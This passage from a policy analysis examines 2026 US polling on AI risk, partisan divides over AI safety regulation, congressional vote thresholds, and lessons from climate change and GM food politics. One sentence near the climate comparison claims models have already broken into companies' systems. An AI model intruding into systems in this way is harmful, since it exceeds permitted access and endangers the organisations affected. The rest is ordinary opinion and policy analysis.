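| Limit the building of data centers | 69 | 43 | 26 | Reuters/Ipsos, October |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88 | 59 | 29 | Quinnipiac, March |

Republican majorities take the worried or pro-regulation side in six of the eight rows.

### Belief in the risk

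In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI safety measures, published a YouGov poll in which 76 percent of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Republicans (78 percent) and Democrats (75 percent) were about equally likely to think so.

National polls from 2026 show similar levels of concern about what AI could do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults in September were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

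About three quarters of Americans think catastrophic AI risk is worth worrying about, but far fewer think catastrophe is likely. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June thought human extinction from AI was likely. Safety advocates tend to quote the larger figure, but both are fair answers to different questions. Americans are also more worried about misuse than about loss of control. Quinnipiac found in September that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing it on their own.

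The AP-NORC survey is the best recent evidence on how views about losing control of AI vary by party. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The question is weak because hardly anyone would say human control is unimportant. A Republican who agrees with Trump that an AI takeover is a hoax could still answer "extremely important".

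Republicans and Democrats differ more about how fast AI is developing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who said that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". Trump opposed a slowdown, so some people's views of him may have influenced their answers to the question about speed.

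In Quinnipiac's March survey, the parties were 11 points apart in the share at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 21 points apart in the share very concerned. A year earlier, Pew had found the parties equally concerned about AI in daily life. The two pollsters asked different questions, so this doesn't prove that a divide opened between the surveys.

The first test of an identity marker is whether party predicts a view better than other traits do. In the March poll, views on AI regulation met this test, but expectations of harm in daily life did not. Democrats were 29 points more likely than Republicans to think the government was doing too little to regulate AI, while the gap was 3 points between women and men and 9 points between graduates and others. On whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, the party gap was only 7 points. Women were 12 points more likely than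 men to expect more harm than good, and people in households earning under $50,000 were 19 points more likely to expect it than those in households earning over $200,000.

### Support for safety rules

That 29-point gap probably overstates how much the parties disagree about regulation. Quinnipiac asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI". Trump was president in March 2026, so Democrats could have said no out of general distrust of his administration, and Republicans could have said yes out of loyalty to it. The gap was 19 points on the October question about stricter regulation. The two polls differ in other ways, but the gap should be smaller when respondents aren't asked to judge the administration.

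Most Republicans want more regulation of AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March, 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Support is even broader for independent safety standards, which are closer to what safety advocates ask for. Quinnipiac reported in September that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet such standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed this. If about three in ten respondents were Republicans, no more than about 30 percent of Republicans were opposed, even if every opponent was a Republican, which is unlikely. A president who rejects binding rules on frontier models disagrees with most of his own voters on this question, or at least with their first reaction to it.

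Republican and Democratic voters disagree more about how to regulate AI than about whether to, much as their legislators do. In March, 86 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted some federal rule on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. But Democrats preferred a ban to mandatory disclosure, by 45 percent to 41, while Republicans preferred disclosure, by 51 percent to 32.

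Republican and Democratic voters disagree more about international rules. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. An international treaty on frontier models would therefore start with much less Republican support than a domestic testing law.

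### Feelings about AI and the people who build it

Republicans like AI more than Democrats do, but they are not enthusiastic. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March and found that 57 percent thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). According to an NBC text that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, Republicans were evenly split, with 33 percent positive about AI and 33 percent negative, while 20 percent of Democrats were positive and 56 percent negative. Independents were closer to Democrats, at 26 percent positive and 48 percent negative.

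Beliefs about who gains and loses from AI are part of the reason. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found a party divide in these beliefs. Canadians vote for different parties, so a pattern that covers both countries would have more to do with left and right than with Trump.

Quinnipiac's March figures on jobs suggest that these beliefs owe little to personal experience. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected this. Among employed people, similar shares of Republicans (26 percent) and Democrats (24 percent) were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. People know their own work, but they rely on politicians and the news to form a view of the whole labor market, and what they hear depends on their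 party.

Distrust of the AI industry is widespread, but Republicans are more likely than Democrats to be undecided. In March, 54 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans said the people or organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests. Only 5 percent of Republicans said the leaders did represent them, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough to answer.

Few voters know who runs the leading AI companies. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey conducted from 1 to 5 October by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 83 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei and 65 percent with Sam Altman. Amodei was little known even though Trump's allies had spent weeks attacking him. Ratings of better-known executives differ by party. Elon Musk's net favorability (the favorable share minus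 the unfavorable share) was 31 points among Republicans and minus 20 among all Americans. Mark Zuckerberg's was minus 12 among Republicans, which was also higher than among all Americans.

### Approval of Trump and trust in the parties

More Americans disapprove than approve of Trump's handling of AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent of adults approved and 67 percent disapproved. Navigator found 33 percent approval and 52 percent disapproval.

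Neither party has gained issue ownership of AI, though Democrats led narrowly in most polls that asked about it.

| Poll, 2026 | Trust Democrats (%) | Trust Republicans (%) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 51 | 46 | About 3% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23 | 21 | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Navigator, 1–5 October | 32 | 23 | 44% neither or unsure |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 26 | 19 | 49% neither, 6% both equally |

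The April figures come from a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters. The last row comes from Ipsos (2026), which asked half of its 2,545 respondents this question. By contrast, a New York Times/Siena poll in September found a small Republican lead on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) called that lead the party's only bright spot in the survey.

Ipsos asked about 13 issues, and more people chose "neither" on AI than on any other issue, including corruption. Democrats led by 7 points on AI and by 8 points in the same poll's question on the House vote among registered voters. The AI lead is about what one would expect if people with no view of AI policy named the party they planned to vote for. Democrats have a distinct advantage on healthcare, where they led by 23 points.

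Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each group chose neither party.

### A worked example from September 2026

One poll shows how much the party gap depends on the question. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a single page of results from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 15 and 16 September, right after Trump's "hoax" post. It does not name a pollster, but its description of its methods closely matches that of *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute that also had 1,007 likely voters. The institute may well have run both, but the resemblance isn't proof. It is safest to treat the numbers as coming from an advocate and to rely on comparisons within the poll, since any bias in the sample would affect all of its questions.

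| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is my top priority when it comes to AI | 80 | 73 | 80 − 73 = 7 |
| I disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86 | 18 | 86 − 18 = 68 |
| I disapprove of Trump's handling of his job | 95 | 23 | 95 − 23 = 72 |

Among the same respondents, surveyed on the same two days, Republicans and Democrats were 7 points apart on AI safety and 68 points apart on Trump's AI policy.

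The 7-point gap may be due to chance. For a slightly larger poll in August, Ipsos (2026) reported margins of error of 5.6 points for Republicans and 5.3 for Democrats. The margin for the difference between two such groups is the square root of 5.6² + 5.3², or 7.7 points. That margin is a little smaller when opinion is as lopsided as it is here, but chance alone could still produce a gap of about 7 points, though not one of 68.

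The bottom row shows that disapproval of Trump's AI policy divides the parties almost exactly as much as disapproval of Trump does, so the AI question mostly measures what people think of him. Describing the gap as a "68-point divide on AI" would be badly misleading.

Republicans were also much less sure of Trump's AI policy than of Trump. Seventy-seven percent approved of his job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent weren't sure. When asked whether Trump prioritized innovation or safety, 42 percent of Republicans said innovation. Since 73 percent put safety first themselves, at least 15 percent of Republicans (73 + 42 − 100) must have thought the president's priority was the opposite of their own. Presumably many of them planned to vote for his party anyway.

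### Before and after the "hoax" post

The clearest sign of sorting predates the post. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares how many people were confident in late 2024 and in August 2026 that AI would act in the public interest. The share fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. The national figure barely changed and was 46 percent in August.

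This is close to the sorted column of the invented electorate, in which the parties move apart and the average stays the same. But it is not sorting on AI safety, since a Republican could have gained confidence in AI since 2024 and still favor tests for frontier models. People may also trust AI more when their own party governs the country that builds it, and the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump during this period.

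Only surveys that repeat a question can show whether the post changed anything. There are three, and they don't agree.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, six days after the post, 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a change of less than roughly 4 points may be sampling error. The published comparison covers the public as a whole, so Republicans and Democrats could have moved in opposite directions.

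Quinnipiac's repeated question has the same limitation. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 percent in late September. Over the same period, opposition to a data center in one's own community rose from 65 to 72 percent, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

In Navigator's September polling, 47 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 48 percent unfavorably. By early October, the split was 54 to 39, a 16-point rise in net favorability. This shift is consistent with Republicans following Trump, who had dismissed the danger and then hosted a friendly lunch for AI executives.

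But there are several reasons for caution. Navigator's report gives no exact dates for the September survey, so it may have come after the post. If the number of Republicans was similar to that in the Ipsos poll, a change in either share would need to be about 8 points to rule out chance. The favorable share rose by 7 points and the unfavorable share fell by 9. Republicans had also been just as positive in December 2025, when 55% were favorable and 38% unfavorable, so the low result in September may be the unusual one. Warnings from AI researchers filled the news that month, and Republicans may have become alarmed and then calmed down, whether or not Trump influenced them.

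People outside the Republican Party must have become more favorable to AI too. Net favorability among all Americans rose by 10 points, from minus 9 to plus 1. If Republicans made up 40 percent of the sample, their 16-point shift accounts for 6.4 of those points, so everyone else must have shifted by 6 points on average. The question was about liking AI, which is different from believing that it could cause a catastrophe.

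Even with a large sample, a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The staff warnings and the "hoax" post came within days of each other and were likely to push opinion in opposite directions, so unchanged poll results could mean that neither had any effect or that their effects canceled out. Most polls also interview different people each time. If Republicans who worried about AI grew tired of Trump and began to call themselves independents, the remaining Republicans would look less worried even though nobody had changed their mind about AI.

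Interviewing the same people more than once shows which of them changed their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has one such panel, and it reinterviewed 1,241 of the original 1,330 respondents in June and July. Another round after September would show any later changes, though only an experiment could show what caused them.

### Divisions among Republicans

In the August Ipsos poll, 35 percent of Republicans strongly approved of Trump's performance, 47 percent somewhat approved, and 18 percent disapproved. If dismissing AI risk were becoming a test of loyalty to Trump, the strong approvers should dismiss it and the disapprovers should not. The polls above give AI results only for Republicans as a whole, so the evidence for such a split is indirect.

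The October Reuters/Ipsos poll found that a third of Republicans thought the administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or not taking them seriously at all. Even if everyone in the 18 percent who disapproved of Trump in August held this view, another 15 percent of Republicans must have held it while approving of him. That would be almost one in five of his Republican supporters. (The two polls are six weeks apart and the later one covers only registered voters, so this is a rough estimate.)

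*Trump and AI* gives a larger figure. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's overall performance and 40 percent approved of his AI policy, so at least 37 percent approved of his performance but not of his AI policy. Most of them were probably unsure rather than opposed. These voters matter more than the party's small anti-Trump wing to a Republican senator considering a vote for mandatory testing, because they approve of Trump and haven't yet decided that loyalty to him requires a view on AI.

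Few Republicans prefer the Democratic Party on AI. When Fox News made voters choose between the parties in April, 13 percent of Republicans picked Democrats to handle AI and 84 percent picked Republicans.

### How much voters care

AI ranks near the bottom when voters list their priorities. In a July poll by Puck (2026), 2 percent of voters called it the biggest issue facing the country and another 2 percent put it second, while 45 percent put the cost of living first or second. Ipsos did not list AI as an answer when it asked in August about the country's most important problem, and only 7 percent chose "other".

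Even voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction rarely rank it among their top issues. In Jain's survey, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some may not really believe the answer they gave the pollster. Others may think their vote can't affect the risk, or may have more urgent concerns, such as paying rent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, the top issue for most Americans.

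The results are very different when the question itself mentions AI. *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from September, found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition, 73 percent for big companies and 60 percent for illegal immigration. These answers seem sincere, but like the exit polls, they are a poor guide to what decides votes.

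Because AI is a low priority for voters, it is hard to predict how the party gap will change. People who seldom think about AI have no reason to use their opinion on it to show their political identity, but they also have little to lose by adopting their party's opinion once they hear it.

### How wording, panels and sponsors affect the results

The results in the table on trust in the parties depend heavily on the choices each pollster offered. Fox News gave voters almost no way to avoid naming a party, and 97 percent named one. Ipsos offered "neither", and half of respondents chose it. Opinion could not have changed that much between April and October. The Fox figures make AI look like a closely contested partisan issue, while the Ipsos figures suggest that voters hardly associate it with either party yet. The Ipsos format is more informative about sorting because it doesn't force respondents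 to pick a party.

Support for a slowdown varies for the same reason. In mid-September, 55 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. A week later, Quinnipiac offered four statements about what AI companies should do, and 77 percent chose either slowing down (47 percent) or stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems (30 percent). Much of the 22-point difference probably comes from people who would say "not sure" if a pollster made that answer easy to give.

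Asking people to choose between two goals also exaggerates how firmly they hold either one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favored careful development and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China. But when Quinnipiac asked about the goals separately, 81 percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China was important, so many people want both. A Republican leader who says that safety rules would let China take the lead is appealing to a goal that many supporters of safety share.

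Even simple questions about whether people like AI produce inconsistent results. In NBC's March poll, 33 percent of Republicans had a positive view of AI, and 54 percent did in Navigator's October poll. A third of Republicans took neither side in NBC's poll, compared with 7 percent in Navigator's, so much of the difference comes from how easily respondents could stay neutral. Republicans may not have become more positive about AI between the two polls.

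Results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, and AP-NORC and Ipsos use randomly recruited panels. *Trump and AI* and the AI Policy Institute's June poll used web panels, which typically consist of people who volunteered to take surveys. Pollsters can adjust such a sample to match the country's mix of ages, races and education levels, and discard people who fail attention checks. But they can't easily correct for the possibility that people who answer online surveys for small rewards are more comfortable with technology than other Americans, which could make AI look more popular than it is. Comparisons between the parties should be distorted less, as long as the panel's Republicans and Democrats are unusual in the same way.

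Advocates who sponsor polls choose what to ask and how to introduce it. In one June question, AIPI (2026) told voters that the government had been working with major companies to let its experts test the most advanced models before release, and that the tests would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. To voters who had never heard of model testing, this suggested that companies were already cooperating and that going without tests might risk a nuclear attack. The description is accurate, but an opponent would have mentioned delays, costs and China. Results from such questions show how voters react to the advocates' case, but they overstate how many voters already held the view.

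The evidence that Americans broadly prefer safety doesn't depend on advocates' polls, however. Reuters/Ipsos, which has no stake in the matter, found in September that 73 percent of Americans thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the world, while 23 percent thought the reverse. The 2023 finding that Republicans feared extinction as much as Democrats did is less reliable because it comes from an advocate's poll. A neutral pollster would need to repeat the 2023 wording and publish the answers by party to show whether that is still true.

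## What a party divide would cost AI safety policy

Most Republican voters want stricter rules for AI, but Republican politicians can block them. No law on frontier models can pass before 2029 without support from Trump or from many Republicans in Congress. If the party unites against AI safety, advocates will lose that support, and the rules they do win may last only until Republicans return to power. Both have happened to climate policy. But waiting for the parties to agree also has drawbacks, which some advocates think are worse.

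### The votes needed in 2027 and 2028

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026) and at least 259 House seats. Three House races were still open on 2 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

A filibuster takes 60 senators to end, and a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override, as the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* explains. The Constitution, quoted on the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* page, requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If everyone votes and no Democrat defects, the sums are:

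| Goal | Senate votes | Republican senators needed | House votes | House Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill that Trump signs | 60 | 60 − 56 = 4 | 218 | None |
| Override Trump's veto | 67 | 67 − 56 = 11 | 290 | 28 to 31 |
| Approve a treaty | 67 | 67 − 56 = 11 | No House vote | None |

Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy, John Thune and Ted Cruz look like possible votes for an AI safety bill. All four worked on proposals for frontier models in 2026, though they wanted different things. For every Democrat who opposes a bill as too weak or too harsh, it needs one more Republican vote. Democrats also lost some likely partners in the midterms, since the seats they gained include those of Susan Collins in Maine and Thom Tillis in North Carolina, two Republicans who had often worked with them.

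Eleven senators would be a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate, and 28 to 31 representatives about a sixth of those in the House. All of them would have to vote against a president of their own party. By July 2019 Congress had overridden only 111 vetoes, or 4.3 percent of all vetoes, according to Stuessy (2019). It first overrode a Trump veto in January 2021, on the annual defense bill, which he had rejected partly because it left websites' legal immunity in place. Republicans who would not oppose him over technology policy alone did so over the military budget, so the defense bill may be the best place for AI rules that Trump dislikes.

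Republicans can also help override a veto by not voting, because an override needs two-thirds of only the members who vote. If ten Republican senators were absent, 60 of the remaining 90 would be enough, and Democrats would again need only four Republicans. Absences don't help against a filibuster, because ending one takes three-fifths of all senators, present or not, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains.

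Trump's signature is therefore worth the votes of seven Republican senators and about 30 representatives. Basu judged in September that Trump's position made agreement on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress. That may be too gloomy, because the accord Trump signed two weeks later allows for turning its measures into law. But Basu is right that the main harm from a party divide would be the president's opposition, since advocates can't replace him the way they could replace a few hostile senators fairly easily.

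A simple majority of senators could abolish the filibuster, but that wouldn't solve this problem because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, as Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Bills on taxes and spending can already pass with 51 votes through budget reconciliation. Democrats could try to fund government testers that way, but a requirement to submit models for testing probably wouldn't qualify.

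A smaller change, proposed by Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Republican, could matter more for AI. It would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority and keep the 60-vote threshold for the rest. Mesa reports that the plan needs 67 votes and that its sponsors want a decision before Daines leaves in January. If it passed, a handful of Republican cosponsors could have the same effect as four Republican votes and prevent other senators from filibustering a bill.

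### How long orders and laws last

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation ended frontier developers' duty to report safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to give that reporting a firmer legal basis but had not finished it.

The trade publication PPC Land (2026) describes Trump's June 2026 order as setting up a voluntary version of almost exactly what he had abolished. In the 17 months between the abolition and the new order, no federal rule required developers to show the government their models before release or provided a voluntary process for doing so, although some companies had separate testing agreements. The new order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

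Executive orders can survive a change of party in the White House. Biden left in force two orders on AI from Trump's first term, one on research and one on the government's own use of AI. Presidents mostly revoke orders they associate with the other party, and the 2024 Republican platform had made Biden's AI order a symbol of the Democratic Party.

Laws are harder to undo, but two from August 2022 suggest that party also affects whether laws last. Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, one week before the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy. Seventeen Republican senators voted for the chips law and none for the climate law. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* named both among the laws that Republicans might try to reverse after they won full control of the government in 2024.

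In July 2025 Republicans passed a tax and spending law that ended the tax credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. The same law raised the credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. Trump had asked Congress in March to scrap the CHIPS Act, but Congress ignored him. Much of the clean energy investment had gone to Republican districts, and about twenty House Republicans had asked their leaders to protect the clean energy credits, but nearly all of them voted for the final bill.

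Two laws are too few to show whether bipartisan votes help a law survive. Chips had a national security argument that electric cars lacked, which may explain both why some Republicans voted for the chips law in 2022 and why it has survived. The Affordable Care Act, an exception to the pattern, passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and a Republican Senate failed to repeal it in 2017 by 49 votes to 51. By then millions of people had insurance through the law and would have noticed its repeal. Tests of frontier models would have no such defenders, because people can't identify a disaster that a test prevented.

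Research on a much longer period is somewhat reassuring for advocates. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers major repeals from 1877 to 2012, reports that repeals were more common when the majority party was ideologically united and had come to power after a long time in the minority. Republicans are only now losing Congress, so if they win it back soon, they will have had less time to accumulate laws they want to repeal. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argue that divided government and House-Senate disagreement at the time a law passes also affect how likely later Congresses are to amend it. Amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it.

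AI rules should be harder for Congress to repeal than the climate subsidies were. Republicans cut those subsidies through budget reconciliation, with 51 Senate votes. Repealing a requirement that developers test their models would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, as would passing one.

The president is the greater danger to a testing law. In April 2024, large majorities of both parties voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline through 2025. A president who thinks AI risk is a hoax could do the same to a testing law, or appoint someone who approves every model after a cursory review. Bipartisan votes protect the text of a law, but its enforcement depends on the president, so advocates need Republicans who take the danger seriously.

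### Treaties

A party divide would do the most damage to a treaty, because treaties face the highest Senate threshold and about 6 in 10 Republican voters already want the United States to regulate AI independently. Trump has rejected working with China on AI safety, so a treaty won't come up before 2029. A Democratic president could then bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, as Obama did to join the Paris climate agreement. Trump withdrew from Paris, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again on the day he returned to office. China would have little reason to accept limits on its own AI developers in exchange for an American promise that might last only four years.

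An environmental treaty can still win the two-thirds vote it needs in the Senate. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. American manufacturers already had substitutes to sell and wanted the treaty, and its supporters talked about jobs and exports at least as much as about the climate. Senator Kennedy of Louisiana, now a sponsor of kill switch legislation for AI, had earlier led the push for a domestic law on the same gases.

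Senate approval doesn't protect a treaty permanently, though. The Senate approved the main United Nations climate treaty in 1992, under a Republican president and without a recorded vote. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from it in January 2026, although the United States had by then been a member for more than three decades.

### How rarely one party gets its way

The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee have tracked whether majority parties in Congress achieved their priorities. In the most partisan kind of victory, a party gets most of what it wanted while most of the other party's members vote no in both chambers and none of their top leaders supports the law. Maryland Today reports that they found ten such victories among 254 priorities over about 30 years, or 4 percent. Nine of the ten came when one party held both Congress and the White House, and the tenth was a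 budget rule that didn't need the president's signature. Democrats will not have that unified control in 2027, because they will not hold the White House.

Important laws follow this pattern too. In a Niskanen Center article, Curry and Lee report that 90 percent of landmark laws since 2010 had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber.

In Curry and Lee (2022), *One Obstacle among Many*, the count extends to 284 priorities from 1985 to 2020:

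| Outcome for the majority party | Unified government (%) | Divided government (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Got most of what it wanted | 35 | 15 |
| Got some of what it wanted | 22 | 34 |
| Got nothing | 43 | 51 |

If AI safety becomes a Democratic priority in 2027, the right-hand column is a reasonable starting point for a forecast. Total failure is the most likely result, and a compromise is more than twice as likely as a clear win. Even these odds may overstate an AI bill's chances, because the data cover only party leaders' top goals. Mesa names health care and tariffs as parts of Schumer's plan for the first 100 days but does not mention AI.

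The figures don't prove that seeking Republican partners makes a bill more likely to pass. Congress's rules block most partisan bills, so the bills that pass are bound to look bipartisan, and some had broad support simply because they were popular or cheap. Curry and Lee also found that majority parties failed more often because of internal disagreement than because of the filibuster. Democrats could face this problem as well as Republican opposition, because they disagree about whether to pause AI development, who should test models, and whether to give up any state laws.

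### How climate change became a party issue

When Trump dismissed AI risk, he compared it to climate change, which is the best-documented case of a scientific warning becoming a party issue. In 1997, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans, as the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported in *A Widening Gap* (2008). In 2010, the figures were roughly 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans.

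The partisan gap on climate grew by about three points a year between 1997 and 2008, slowly enough to escape notice at first. In the Ipsos poll used earlier as a guide to sampling error, the gap between the parties had a margin of error of up to 7.7 points. For a change in the gap between two such polls, the margin is up to 7.7 × √2, or about 11 points. If the parties separated on AI safety as slowly as they did on climate, polls of that size would take nearly four years to show a change larger than the margin of error.

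Republican politicians did not start out opposed to climate policy. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". John McCain sponsored a cap on emissions in 2003 and ran for president in 2008 promising another. In 2009, eight House Republicans helped pass a Democratic cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212. Democrats held 60 Senate seats for part of that Congress, but the Senate never voted on the bill because senators from states with coal mines and heavy industry wouldn't support it. Then Bob Inglis, a conservative from South Carolina who accepted climate science, lost his 2010 primary in a landslide, and few Republicans wanted to follow his example.

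Researchers disagree about what drove voters apart. Dunlap and McCright emphasize an organized campaign by fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks. In *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), they traced how think tanks promoted a small group of skeptical scientists, who became much more prominent at congressional hearings after Republicans won Congress in 1994. Dunlap and two other colleagues later examined 141 books that questioned environmental problems and found that more than 90 percent had links to conservative think tanks.

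The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula tested whether this campaign could have reached the public. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they analyzed decades of news coverage and found that organized skeptics appeared fairly rarely. Politicians appeared far more often, especially Democrats warning about the climate. Their next paper, *Party Cues in the News* (2021), links messages from Democratic politicians to later growth in Republican skepticism. On this account, many Republicans turned against climate change as a cause because they learned it was a Democratic one before their own leaders had said much about it.

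A third study, *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010. It found that statements and votes by politicians in both parties explained changes in public concern better than extreme weather or new scientific findings did.

These accounts can be reconciled, because a campaign that seldom reached the evening news could still have persuaded Republican legislators and donors, whose positions then reached voters. But the timing doesn't prove what caused the divide, and Democrats may have spoken up because the issue was already dividing the country.

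If Dunlap and McCright are right, advocates of AI safety should worry most about the AI industry's money and its efforts to influence Republican politicians. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that they should also worry about support from prominent Democrats. Basu notes that Barack Obama has been privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority. If Obama did so in public, he would reach many Democrats, but he could also turn Republicans against AI safety, as Al Gore's campaigning may have turned them against action on climate change.

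AI safety differs from climate change in several ways. Oil companies had a common interest in selling oil, while the heads of several AI companies have called for a slower pace, and the AI industry's money went to both sides in 2026. Cutting emissions means changing how people drive and heat their homes, but most voters would not notice the effects of safety tests, though they would notice those of a long pause. AI risk may also become visible sooner, since models have already broken into companies' systems. It is less clear whether this would keep the parties together, because Republicans and Democrats moved apart on climate change even as the evidence for it grew stronger.

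### Genetically modified food

Americans have argued about genetically modified food since the 1990s without dividing by party. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats said such foods were worse for health than others. Kahan also found almost no relationship between political outlook and views on the risk. The debate had much of what divides people over the climate, including a scientific consensus, big corporations and worried activists, but party leaders did not take opposite sides. Both parties had farm-state senators who liked the technology, and no president built a campaign around it.

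Agreement on labeling GM food did not produce a strong law. Vermont began to require labels in July 2016. Within a month, Congress had overridden Vermont's stricter law with a national standard, which passed by 63 votes to 30 in the Senate and 306 to 117 in the House. The national law let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, delayed compliance for years, and gave the Agriculture Department no power to fine violators. Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, fought the bill.

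This is close to what many safety advocates fear from a bipartisan AI law. The industry wanted one national rule instead of fifty, members of both parties agreed, and the national law overrode the strictest state's law. But GM food is a poor guide to whether AI will stay out of party politics. Scientists had mostly concluded that the food was safe to eat, so a weak law did little harm to health, and leaders in both parties could safely ignore the issue. Frontier models are too valuable and too closely tied to Trump's record for politicians to ignore.

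### The case for letting one party own the issue

The examples of GM food and climate spending both support the view that advocates worry too much about party. When a party owns an issue, its supporters expect it to act after it wins. Democrats passed about $370 billion in climate and energy spending in 2022 because their voters, donors and activists had demanded it for years. Republicans cut much of it in 2025, but they left most of the support for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture, and nobody will tear down the factories already built. If the climate movement had waited for Republican votes, the spending might never have passed.

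Curry and Lee's figures support arguments both for and against making AI safety one party's cause. A party in full control of the government got most of what it wanted on 35 percent of its priorities, more than double its rate under divided government. If Democrats win the presidency in 2028 and keep Congress, AI safety would be better off as a top Democratic priority than as a secondary concern for both parties. Relying on one party has already worked in the states, where Democratic legislatures passed all three frontier AI laws.

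Bipartisan bills can rest on a "pseudo-consensus" over light rules. They can also trade away state laws, as the House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would.

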